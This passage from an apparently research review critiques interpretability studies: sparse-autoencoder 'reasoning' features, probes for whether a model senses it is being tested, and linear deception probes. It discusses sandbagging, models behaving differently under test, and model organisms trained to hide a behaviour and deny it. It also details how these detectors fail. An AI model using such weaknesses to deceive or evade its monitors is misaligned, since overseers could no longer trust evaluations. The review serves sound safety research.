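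The table shows the results for the main 14 configurations. The last column combines them, so it counts some features more than once.

| Response to injection | d | Features per 100, by configuration | Share of all 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.8 or more | 23–66 | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16 | 12% |
| Weak | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25 | 18% |
| None | below 0.2 | 10–55 | 26% |

Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of features respond, depending on the configuration. (The first version of the paper, from January 2026, gave 59% to 94%.) Excluding weak responses and counting only medium and strong ones lowers the current range to 29% to 75%.

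In the additional models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 43% to 56% of the candidates responded, but only 1% to 8% responded strongly, and most of the other responses were weak. The evidence that reasoning candidates are mainly word detectors is therefore good for Gemma 3 but much weaker for Gemma 2.

#### What random tokens would show

Any three extra tokens might raise a feature's highest activation, because they add places where the feature can fire, interrupt the sentence and, if they come first, give the passage a strange opening. The natural control is to insert three random tokens, or three tokens that activate some other feature, but none of the eight strategies does this.

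Random tokens probably cannot account for the strong responses. In 8 of the 14 configurations, the average d from injection was higher than the average d between chains of thought and web passages. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, for example, the two averages were 1.47 and 0.89. Random tokens could more easily produce a d of 0.2, so the weak category most needs a random-token control.

A second missing control is to run the test on features unrelated to reasoning. A feature for Arabic script, for example, should respond strongly to injected Arabic words. Knowing how often ordinary features respond would show whether the reasoning candidates depend more on particular words than other features do.

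#### The strongest of eight strategies

Keeping the largest of eight results raises the count, but chance alone would add fewer than one feature per 100. With 500 passages in each condition, a feature that does not respond at all would have a d that varies around zero with a standard deviation of at most about 0.06. The probability that this d reaches 0.2 is less than 0.1% for one strategy and less than 1% for eight.

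The effect is larger for features near a threshold. A feature with a true d of 0.1 under every strategy, which is too small to count, would reach 0.2 about 6% of the time with one strategy and up to 37% of the time with eight. This again affects mainly the weak category and models like Gemma 2 2B, where the average of the largest d values was only 0.21 to 0.28.

Some features may also truly respond to one strategy and not the others. Putting tokens at the start gave the largest d for about 70% of features in the one configuration for which Ma and colleagues report this. They don't give a separate count for each strategy, so their figures don't show how many features would respond if they had only put tokens at the start.

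#### Words as evidence of reasoning

Even a good detector of reasoning might become somewhat more active when "therefore" appears, because the word often signals an inference. So a response to injected words does not prove that a feature detects only words. A detector of reasoning should still respond much less to stray words than to actual reasoning.

For one layer of Gemma 3 12B, Ma and colleagues report an average activation of 417 on web passages, 550 after injection and 558 on chains of thought, so injection closed 94% of the gap. They describe this as parity, but the medians were 26, 69 and 144, and by that measure injection closed only 36% of the gap. A few very high activations probably dominate the averages. This layer had the most features that did not respond to injection, so the gap may close further in other configurations.

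### Counterexamples written by a language model

Some features may respond to a longer pattern that a few inserted tokens cannot reproduce. Ma and colleagues therefore took up to 20 features per configuration that had not responded to injection and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. They gave Gemini each feature's most activating tokens and several texts that activate it, and Gemini proposed a description of what the feature detects. It then wrote five texts that fit the description but contain no reasoning, and five that reword strongly activating chains of thought while keeping the reasoning.

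A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature to more than half of the feature's maximum on the chains of thought. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The process stopped after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. Gemini then gave a final verdict based on all the results.

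Feature 4010 in Gemma 3 4B evidently detects the phrase "First, I need to". It fired just as strongly on "First, I need to wipe the table" as on a chain of thought that began "First, I need to consider the number of marbles". It did not fire on a paraphrase of that chain of thought, which began "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally" and went on to add up the marbles. Other features responded to planning phrases such as "Let's break down" or to formal openings such as "We are given".

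Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the 364 features that had not responded to injection in the main 14 configurations. None qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini gave 236 of these verdicts a high confidence rating. None of the 126 features tested in the other eight configurations qualified either.

#### Is the definition too strict?

Ma and colleagues call a feature genuine only if it fires reliably on reasoning in many domains, does not fire on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and keeps firing when the wording changes. They acknowledge the definition is strict. It excludes a feature that responds partly to reasoning and partly to words, and arguably one for a single kind of reasoning, such as backtracking.

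Karne found that even features for ordinary concepts, whose labels describe content, failed to fire on 7.3% of reworded English sentences. Gemini could write up to 50 paraphrases for each feature. With all 50, a feature that failed at that rate would produce at least three false negatives about 72% of the time, so it could easily fail this part of the test despite being quite reliable.

Most features failed much faster than that, however. Of the 153 features for which the paper reports the number of rounds, 75% needed no more than two. Gemini writes only ten paraphrases in two rounds, so at least 30% of them must have silenced the feature. Gemini deliberately avoided the feature's pattern, which makes its paraphrases a harder test than Karne's, but a feature for reasoning should pass it. The objection about strictness applies mainly to the features that took longer.

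The quality of the counterexamples is a bigger concern. The paper's definition of reasoning includes "deliberative planning", but some of the texts that supposedly contain no reasoning are plans. One begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated", and the narrator then works out which tire looks low. In another, a prisoner plans an escape through a ventilation shaft. A feature for planning ought to fire on both. Conversely, some paraphrases no longer contain any reasoning. One supposed false negative just states that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret ambiguous queries. Having people check the texts without seeing the activations would show how common these errors are.

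The procedure also lacks a positive control, a component that should pass the test. Researchers could train a probe on pairs of texts that share their wording but differ in whether they contain reasoning, and run the same test on the probe. If the probe also failed, the result of 0 out of 248 would partly reflect the difficulty of the test. Without that comparison, the counterexamples are strong evidence about individual features like 4010 but weaker evidence that no candidate tracks reasoning.

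### Why sparsity may favor a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also explain why an autoencoder might learn features for wording even if the model's activations contain more than that. Suppose the activations on a chain of thought combine a fixed cue, such as the effect of the word "wait", with the content of the reasoning. The cue lies along a single direction, while the content changes from text to text and is spread over many directions.

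An autoencoder has to reconstruct both parts with as few active features as possible. Training often enforces this with a penalty on the total activation of all features. In the simplified case that Ma and colleagues analyze, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the strength of every direction, or sets the strength to zero if it is below that amount.

For example, suppose the cue and the content each have a total strength of 1, but the cue lies in one direction while the content is spread over 100 directions with a typical strength of 0.1 each. If the penalty subtracts 0.2 from the strength of each direction, the cue falls from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its energy (the square of its strength). Most of the content directions are weaker than 0.2 and disappear, so by the formula in the paper, only about 1% of the content's energy survives on average. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result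 for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

The argument assumes that the content varies like random noise. If different pieces of reasoning shared something, such as a signal that one statement follows from another, that signal would also lie along a stable direction, and the autoencoder could keep it as easily as the cue. The argument therefore shows how an autoencoder could capture wording instead of reasoning, but it cannot show that reasoning has no stable direction, because it assumes this. It also does not rule out that many features represent reasoning together even if none does so alone, a possibility Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

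### Evidence from steering

If a feature encodes reasoning, amplifying it might make a model reason better. Ma and colleagues amplified each of the three highest-ranked features in one layer of Gemma 3 12B. On AIME 2024, which has 30 competition math problems, accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0% with one feature and to 10.0% with another, and did not change with the third. On GPQA, which has difficult four-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with the three features.

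The paper summarizes these results as "minimal changes or degradations", but a drop of 24 points is not minimal. Two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Steering at this strength seems to have damaged the model generally, so the drops are weak evidence of what these features encode.

Galichin and colleagues instead found improvements when they steered with ten features. They had chosen nine of these from the 46 because the nine improved results on a set of 500 math problems. The largest increases were from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME, or from 16 to 20 problems out of 30, and from 50% to 54% on GPQA. Steering with one feature also made the chains of thought up to 20.5% longer.

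A gain of four problems from the best of ten features could easily be due to chance. The published comparison is with an unsteered model, so it does not show whether random features at the same strength would also have lengthened the chains or raised some scores.

Ma and colleagues argue that better scores would not prove that a feature detects reasoning. They cite earlier work that raised AIME scores by inserting the word "wait" whenever a model was about to stop thinking. A feature that only makes the model write "wait" could have the same effect.

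### Evidence from fine-tuning

The strongest evidence for Galichin and colleagues' features comes from an experiment on when they appear. They first trained an autoencoder using ordinary text and the original Llama 3.1 8B, before DeepSeek trained that model to reason. They then continued training the autoencoder with the reasoning model, with chains of thought, or with both. At each stage, they counted how many of the 46 features had a close match, defined as a feature direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

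| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 0% |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 0% |
| Original | Chains of thought | 4% |
| Reasoning | Chains of thought | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

The 4% match rate counts against the simplest version of the word-detector explanation. The original model also read chains of thought full of "wait" and "maybe", so an autoencoder trained on its activations should have learned features for these words. If the 46 features only detected such words, far more of them should have had a match.

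But the 46 features came from an autoencoder trained on the reasoning model with many chains of thought, and the last row of the table is the closest to that setup. Any features from that autoencoder might match best there, including features for punctuation or chemistry. Galichin and colleagues do not report the same percentages for random features, which would test this. They acknowledge that DeepSeek's training may have rotated some directions, so a feature could exist in both models without counting as a match. A word detector whose direction had shifted would then look like a new reasoning feature.

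The final version of this paper cites sources accessed in December 2025, a month before the critique by Ma and colleagues appeared, and does not respond to it. Ma and colleagues did not test the 46 features directly. They used the same autoencoder but chose their own candidates by effect size, and they tested for reasoning in general, while Galichin and colleagues claim features for uncertainty, exploration and reflection. The directions that Venhoff and colleagues found are not autoencoder features, so the critique's percentages do not apply to them. Running token injection and paraphrases on these features and directions, with random tokens and random features as controls, would be a fairer test of the original claims.

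Some researchers have since tried to make autoencoders less sensitive to single words. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* proposes analyzing whole reasoning steps, on the grounds that token-level autoencoders miss changes in an argument's direction. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which cites Ma and colleagues, proposes autoencoders for chunks of text. Longer units should reduce the influence of any one word, but a step that opens with "First, I need to" still contains that phrase, so features from these autoencoders would need the same controls.

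## Probes for whether a model senses it is being tested

A probe for whether a model senses it is being tested may respond to the test's format instead, because most benchmark questions look nothing like the messages people send to a chatbot. In 2025, researchers reported that probes can read a model's recognition that it is being tested, called "evaluation awareness", from its activations, and that larger models have more of it. Two studies from 2026 examined whether the probes respond to something else, one by separating a prompt's format from its purpose and the other by varying the wording used to build the probe.

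### The 2025 claims

Developers test models for dangerous behavior before releasing them, and the results are useful only if the models behave the same way after release. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that a model could behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. For instance, a model might deliberately fail a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging.

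Asking a model whether it is being tested is a poor measure of whether it recognizes a test, because the question itself suggests one. Unprompted mentions of testing can also mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A probe might detect a model's recognition of a test even when that recognition does not appear in its output.

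Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built such a probe for Llama 3.3 70B:

1. Take 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with the answers "Yes" and "No".
2. Record the activations at the answer token, once for the answer that acknowledges a test and once for the other.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. This gives one direction per layer.
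4. Score new prompts by their average projection onto the direction.

The new prompts were 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of them test questions and half real user requests. The probe had an AUROC of 0.816 at the best of 80 layers. As controls, Nguyen and colleagues tried a random direction (0.517), prompt length (0.584) and the number of special characters (0.598). They concluded that the probe had learned a meaningful feature. The probe also classified as tests 81% to 100% of the prompts in three sets of deception tests and 37% in a fourth. They took this as a sign that such tests look artificial to the model.

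In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) used the same questions and the same 400 prompts on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. A model's score is the largest distance between the probe's AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. An AUROC of 0.3 therefore counts as much as one of 0.7, since a direction that gives tests lower values separates them equally well. They report that the score grows with model size according to a power law, and suggest using this to forecast deceptive behavior in larger models.

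In a later study, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied the method to 11 models and found no such law. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest, and in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 it went up and down across model sizes.

### Crossing format with context

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines what such probes respond to using a 2×2 design, with one set of prompts for each combination of context and format. The context is either a test or real use. The format is either casual or that of a benchmark, such as a question with four lettered options.

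The usual probe is trained on only two of the four cells, benchmark questions and casual requests. The benchmark questions were also longer, with a median of 248 characters against 113 for the requests. Devbunova used histogram matching to remove this difference. She divided the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length, with about 36 questions in each, and matched each bin with an equal number of requests in the same length range. Both sets then had 1,076 prompts and nearly the same distribution of lengths.

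The table shows the share of prompts that each of two probes on Llama 3.1 8B labeled as tests. The standard probe was trained on the prompts in the first and third rows, and the other probe on those in all four.

| Context and format | Source | Standard probe | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark | Three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, GSM8K) | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual | First lines of dialogues in MuTual, a reasoning benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
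| Real use, casual | First messages from shared ChatGPT conversations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real use, benchmark | The same kind of messages, rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The crossed design separates the effects of format and context. Benchmark format raises the share of inputs that the standard probe labels as tests by about 97 percentage points, averaged over both contexts, and a test context raises it by about 2 points, averaged over both formats. For the probe trained on all four cells, the effect of format is about 3 points and that of context is about 96.

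Formal language does not explain the standard probe's errors. When Devbunova had requests rewritten in an academic tone but kept their structure, the probe labeled almost none of them as tests. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites initially contained answers, and removing this small artifact raised the error rate from between 55% and 70% to about 94%.

A probe that flags a question with four lettered options as a test may not be making an error, even if the question began as somebody's request. The model sees only the text of the prompt, and questions in that format are usually tests, so the probe may be detecting a reasonable guess by the model. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave Devbunova's prompts to open models and asked the models to classify them. The best of 32 runs had an AUROC of 0.622, and several models classified nearly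 every prompt in benchmark format as a test. But safety testers worry most about models that recognize realistic scenarios as tests, and a probe that depends on lettered options can't help detect that.

### Context or data source?

Training the probe on all four cells may not fix the problem, because each cell comes from its own dataset or rewriting step. The probe could succeed by learning to recognize the four sources and which two of them count as tests. This is plausible, since earlier work on BERT found that a linear classifier can identify a sentence's dataset from its activations. The evaluation could not rule it out, because the held-out 20% of prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts.

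The casual tests are the weakest category. Devbunova used only the opening line of each MuTual dialogue, without the question that makes it a test, and calls the result a proxy. An opening line such as "I missed the bus again this morning" is neither a test nor a request for help, so a probe can distinguish it from a message to ChatGPT without detecting anything about testing.

Length also becomes a confound again, because the length matching covered only the standard probe's training sets. The MuTual lines are shorter than the other prompts, and the rewritten requests are slightly longer than the benchmark questions. As a result, tests in the pooled training data are shorter on average than real requests.

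A version of Hewitt and Liang's control task could test for source recognition. The same probe would be trained to put benchmark questions and casual requests in one group, and MuTual lines and rewritten requests in the other. The two sources in each group share neither a testing context nor a format. But if the four sources form separate clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can almost always split them into any two pairs. If the probe did about as well on this grouping as on the real one, the real result would be weak evidence that it had learned context.

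Another check is to test the probe on sources that were not in its training data. Devbunova came closest to this by running both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models comply with harmful requests. Neither probe labeled any of the prompts as a test. The probe's success has therefore not carried over to new kinds of test, but this doesn't prove that the repaired probe responds to the source of a prompt, because the model may not have recognized these prompts as tests.

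### Thirty-six ways to frame a test

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, instead keeps the task fixed and changes only what the prompt says about the situation. Noël wrote six paragraphs that describe a test and six that describe real use, which gives 36 pairs. Both paragraphs in a pair are used with the same tasks, and the pair's direction is the average activation under the test framing minus the average under the real-use framing. Topic, format and source therefore cannot explain the difference.

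Noël built these directions in four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and scored them on the same 400 prompts as the earlier studies. The table shows how far the scores for three pairs are from an AUROC of 0.5. All three pairs use the same test framing, a trial monitored by an oversight team.

| Real-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
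| Agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Depending on the row, a researcher would conclude that awareness increases with size, decreases with size, or is unrelated to it. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranges from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative values.

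Chance alone could produce a range this wide. If four models have normally distributed scores unrelated to their size, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. The highest of 36 independent correlations would then typically be about 0.95 and the lowest about −0.95, which is close to what Noël found. Noël also notes that the correlations from both earlier studies fall within this range, as almost any correlation would.

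A better test is whether each pair's trend is repeatable. Noël split the scoring prompts into random halves 20 times and calculated the slope of score against size in each half. Across the 36 pairs, the slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for using only half the prompts. So the trends are mostly stable results of the framing rather than noise from the choice of scoring prompts. They may still have little to do with size, since the four models also differ in other ways. In the last row of the table, the whole decline comes from the smallest model.

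The directions also depend on the framing. Two directions built from the same pair of framings on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.375. That average is still far above the similarity between random directions, so the framings have something in common. This could be the concept of being tested or something else the paragraphs share, such as mentions of supervision.

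### Why more test items barely help

Noël measured how much of a score reflects the model using generalizability theory, a method from psychology for measurements that depend on how they are taken. It divides the variance of the scores into parts due to the model, the framing, the items and their combinations. Consistent differences between models account for 0.8% of the variance. Much of the rest arises because the ranking of the models changes with the framing.

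Researchers can reduce such variation by averaging over several framings or more items. The reliability of the resulting comparison between models is

R = V_m / (V_m + V_mf/k + V_mi/n + V_r/(k × n))

Here k is the number of framing pairs and n is the number of blocks of items. V_m is the variance between the models' long-run average scores, which the researcher wants to measure. V_mf is the variance from differences between models that change with the framing, V_mi is the variance from differences that change with the item, and V_r is the remaining variance. R is 1 if the averaged scores reflect only lasting differences between models and 0 if they reflect none.

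If V_m is set to 1, Noël's published results imply values of roughly 47 for V_mf, 3.5 for V_mi and 4.5 for V_r. With one framing pair and one block of items, R is 1/(1 + 47 + 3.5 + 4.5), or 0.018. Using ten times as many items reduces only the last two terms, so R rises to 1/(1 + 47 + 0.35 + 0.45), or 0.020. Using ten times as many framings instead reduces the 47 to 4.7, and R rises to 1/(1 + 4.7 + 3.5 + 0.45), or 0.10. Because adding items leaves the largest term unchanged, R would reach only 0.021 with unlimited items and a single framing pair. With unlimited framings and the study's own number of items, R would reach 0.541, which is below the conventional standard of 0.80.

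A good probe can still have a low R if the models are too similar to rank reliably, which may be the case for these four. Averaged over all framings, their scores differ by at most 0.023, compared with 0.102 in the published results. If the models differed as much as their published scores do, about nine framing pairs would be enough to raise R to 0.80.

Published scores depend on details of the scoring procedure as well as on the framing. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the published descriptions. They differed in details such as which layers to search and whether to drop tokens that contain only spaces. In an analysis that included them, the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

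### Surface checks on the scoring set

Noël, Manek and the two teams from 2025 all score their directions on the same 400 prompts. The test prompts are mostly multiple-choice questions, and the non-test prompts are requests from real users. Noël trained a bag-of-words classifier on these prompts, which uses only word counts and not a language model's activations. It had an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. Words like "choice" and "would" indicated a test, and words like "write" and "me" indicated a request.

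Nguyen and colleagues had checked length and special characters separately, and neither separated the prompts well, but these controls did not cover the difference in vocabulary. The bag-of-words result shows that a direction could score well by responding to almost any property that distinguishes multiple-choice questions from requests. It does not prove that the probes use vocabulary, because the classifier learned from the labels of these prompts while the probes did not.

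Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on the original prompts and tested it on rewritten versions, where its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. They conclude that the model's representation does not depend on format. But the result can rule out wording as the explanation only if the rewriting removed the differences in wording between tests and requests.

To find out how well a direction without the claimed content does, Noël permuted the labels that define it. The published direction is an average of differences, one for each question:

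direction = (1/n) × Σ (a_i − b_i)

Here a_i is the activation for the answer to question i that acknowledges a test, and b_i is the activation for the other answer. The control flips the sign of about half of the differences between a_i and b_i, chosen at random. Everything else stays the same, including the search for the best layer.

Noël compared these permuted directions with Manek's published scores for four Qwen models, using both prompt formats in the released code. On average, the permuted directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For the 7B model, they beat the published score in both formats. The published score was at least two standard deviations above the permuted directions' scores for one model in the first format and for two other models in the second, but not for any model in both formats.

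Directions without the right content can score this well because the two kinds of prompt differ along so many directions. For a random direction,

average d² ≈ |δ|² / V_total

where d is Cohen's d, |δ| is the distance between the average activations of the two kinds of prompt, and V_total is the variance within each kind, summed over all dimensions. Converting d to AUROC, Noël predicts an average of 0.570 for a random direction at a single layer, and the measured average was 0.599. Searching dozens of layers for the best one then raises the score further.

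This also explains why the random-direction control in Nguyen and colleagues' study scored close to chance, at 0.517. Random directions are as likely to give tests low scores as high ones, so their AUROCs average about 0.5 even when most of them separate the prompts. The study also tried random directions on only one layer, but tried the real probe on 80. For the smallest and largest Qwen models, the permuted directions' average scores correspond to AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.72. The 0.816 for Llama 70B is well above that range, but Noël did not run the control on that model.

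### What survives

Probe scores for test awareness still rise with model size after correcting for the choice of layer. Chaudhary and colleagues' scores have a correlation of 0.600 with model size. Choosing the best of many layers raises every score, and Noël estimated that this increase makes up 30% of a typical score. Subtracting it lowers the correlation only to 0.561, because the increase is similar for small and large models.

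With 15 models, a correlation of 0.561 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.83. The trend is probably real for these models and this set of questions, but model size explains only about a third of the variation in the scores, which is too little for useful forecasts. The trend could also reflect something other than awareness, such as larger models representing the difference between multiple-choice questions and requests more clearly. Permuting the labels would test this, but Noël could not run that control without new activations from all 15 models.

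The trend also depends on which models are included. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, and suggested that these models had seen the test data in training. If so, small Qwen models should do unusually well under any framing. In Noël's experiment, the small models beat the larger ones with only 18 of the 36 pairs, so the framing is a plausible alternative explanation.

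Manek also found that awareness is easiest to read in late layers of small models and early layers of large ones, but this finding held up less well. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network's depth, and in one case across 83%. Many layers score almost equally well, so the position of the best one is mostly due to chance.

Noël's main experiment tested only four models from one family, none above 7 billion parameters, so 0.8% is a rough estimate of the model's share of the variance. Noël repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. The correlation with model size again varied in sign, ranging from −0.622 to +0.999 for Qwen3 and from −0.843 to +0.995 for OLMo 2. But the model's share of the variance rose to 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo 2, and most framing pairs gave a positive trend,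 including 83% of those for OLMo 2. The trend found with a single framing is therefore unreliable, but not arbitrary.

The 36 pairs were also designed rather than sampled from what researchers use. They are paragraphs of instructions, while Nguyen and colleagues used yes-or-no questions, so the experiment does not show how much rewording those questions would change the published scores. Noël tested a way of measuring awareness, which leaves open whether the models have it.

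### Sixteen matched pairs

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, use 16 pairs of prompts matched for task, style and length, a tighter construction taken from earlier work on steering. One prompt in a pair might begin "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The direction is the average difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token. Matching the prompts rules out shared features, such as topic and format, as explanations for the direction, but it could still reflect the word "evaluator".

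The prompts used to score a direction can be mismatched even when its training pairs are matched. Heidari and colleagues score the direction on questions from an honesty benchmark and messages from real users, and acknowledge that these differ in topic, style and length. A direction can separate such sets because of these differences, regardless of how it was built.

Donnelly and colleagues tested a direction from the same 16 pairs against a better label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol "§" to its answer whenever it recognizes a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. The symbol labels each prompt independently of the prompt's source. They built the direction in the original model, which had not been trained to use the symbol, and applied it just before the trained model began to reason.

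Across four sets of prompts, the direction's median AUROC was 0.485, no better than guessing. On one set, the BBH reasoning problems, it was 0.931. But the BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. One token later, at the start of the reasoning, the direction's AUROC on BBH was 0.427.

The symbol is an imperfect label because it mostly follows the cues of exam-style questions. On the harmful requests in HarmBench, it appeared only 5% of the time. Adding the direction to the model's activations raised that rate to 41%, and subtracting the direction lowered it to 0.2%. The direction can therefore change whether the model marks a prompt as a test, even though its score on an unaltered prompt barely predicts this.

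## Probes for deception

A model that lies to reach a goal may show no sign of lying in its output, so researchers have tried to detect lies from its activations. In most of their test data, a model that lies is also saying something false, playing a character or following an instruction to mislead. A probe could respond to any of these rather than to an intention to deceive.

### Training on honest and dishonest instructions

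Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, built two widely used probes for Llama 3.3 70B. They trained one of them on pairs of instructions:

1. Take a short factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth."
2. Insert it as the model's reply to two prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a dishonest person.
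3. Record the activations at every token of the reply except the last five.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell from these activations which prompt came before the reply.

A new response's score is the average of the classifier's scores over its tokens. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the last five tokens are left out so that the classifier sees only a fragment, such as "The blue whale is the", and cannot learn whether the finished statement is true. The other probe comes from short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

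Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests and answers, as a control and set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of its responses. The main AUROCs for distinguishing deceptive from honest responses were 0.96 to 0.999, on tests such as concealing insider trading. The probe flagged 96% of the deceptive responses in a set of role-play scenarios.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a response by its average score. When they set the threshold from these averages instead, that last figure, the share of deceptive responses caught, fell from 96% to 73.2%.

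It is also unclear whether the test responses are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the insider trading test has the model play a trading bot called Alpha. In a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard hiding a security breach from the president, and its answer included stage directions about its posture and expression. A model that treats a prompt as fiction may not intend to deceive anyone, so a detector could score well on these tests by detecting role-play rather than deception.

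### Near-miss controls

A probe that gives low scores to everyday chat, such as Alpaca responses, could be detecting role-play, deliberate falsehoods or reasons to lie, because everyday chat rarely contains any of them. A stronger test uses near-miss controls, which keep the falsehood or the deceptive wording but remove the intent to deceive.

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on human-like misbehavior in AI, tests both probes on eight kinds of near miss. In some, the model completes a fact sarcastically, plays a game called "Wrong Answers Only", or speaks as a medieval peasant or a newly arrived alien. In others, it works with a lie that somebody else wrote, by reciting it as an actor in rehearsal, paraphrasing it, or translating it into Spanish. Every response is labeled "honest", so every flag is a false positive.

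| Control inputs | Instruction-pair probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactual, recital | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Alien, paraphrase, translation | below 36% | below 36% |

These rates are strong evidence that neither probe responds only to deceptive intent. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes detect role-play, false information or any text related to deception. But the rates are low for translations and paraphrases, which contain lies just as recitals do, so a lie in the text is not enough to trigger the probes reliably. The probes may respond to the actor speaking the lie in the first person. Or translations and paraphrases may score low because they often come with neutral remarks, such as "Here's a paraphrased version", which lower the average score.

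The peasant sincerely believes the false things he says, and the instruction-pair probe flagged only 4% of his statements. This counts in the probe's favor, since it shows that some falsehoods and some role-play don't trigger it. The alien is a weaker test because its answer in the paper's example, that Russia is the largest country, is true.

Whether a probe is wrong to flag a statement also depends on what the probe is for. Smith and colleagues discuss a broader target, statements that the model knows to be false, which would include a deliberately wrong answer in a game. The stress tests are evidence against the claim that the probes detect intent to deceive, but a probe that fails them could still be useful for finding known falsehoods.

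A false-positive rate also describes only one threshold. If every recital scored just above the threshold and every real lie scored far above it, the false-positive rate on recitals would be 100%, but a higher threshold would separate the two perfectly. The AUROC of lies against near misses would show whether such a threshold exists.

### Moving the threshold between control sets

Suppose a probe's scores average 0 on everyday chat, 3 on near misses and 4 on lies, and the scores in each set are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC for lies is 0.998 against chat but only 0.76 against near misses. The table shows what happens when a researcher sets the threshold to flag 1% of one control set and applies it to the other.

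| Control set used for the threshold | Threshold | Chat flagged | Near misses flagged | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 95% |
| Near misses | 5.33 | almost none | 1% | 9% |

Both rows use the same probe and the same lies. A report that gave only the first row's results for chat and lies would make the probe look like an excellent detector, and readers would not learn about the 75%. A deception probe's "1% false-positive rate" therefore depends on the control set as much as on the probe.

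Cooney and colleagues give a real example of a threshold that transfers badly. They fine-tuned Qwen models to have a hidden behavior and to deny it. For example, one version assumes that the user is female but says it has no information about the user's gender. The controls are similar questions that the model should answer honestly, such as whether it knows the user's age. With a threshold set on Alpaca, an instruction-pair probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the probe caught and the share of honest answers it passed.

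However, the AUROC was 0.75. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, a well-placed threshold would have given a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from the threshold, although the detector would still have been weak with the best threshold.

A small change to the threshold can also change how much deception a probe catches, even when the control set stays the same. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 for falsified information. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

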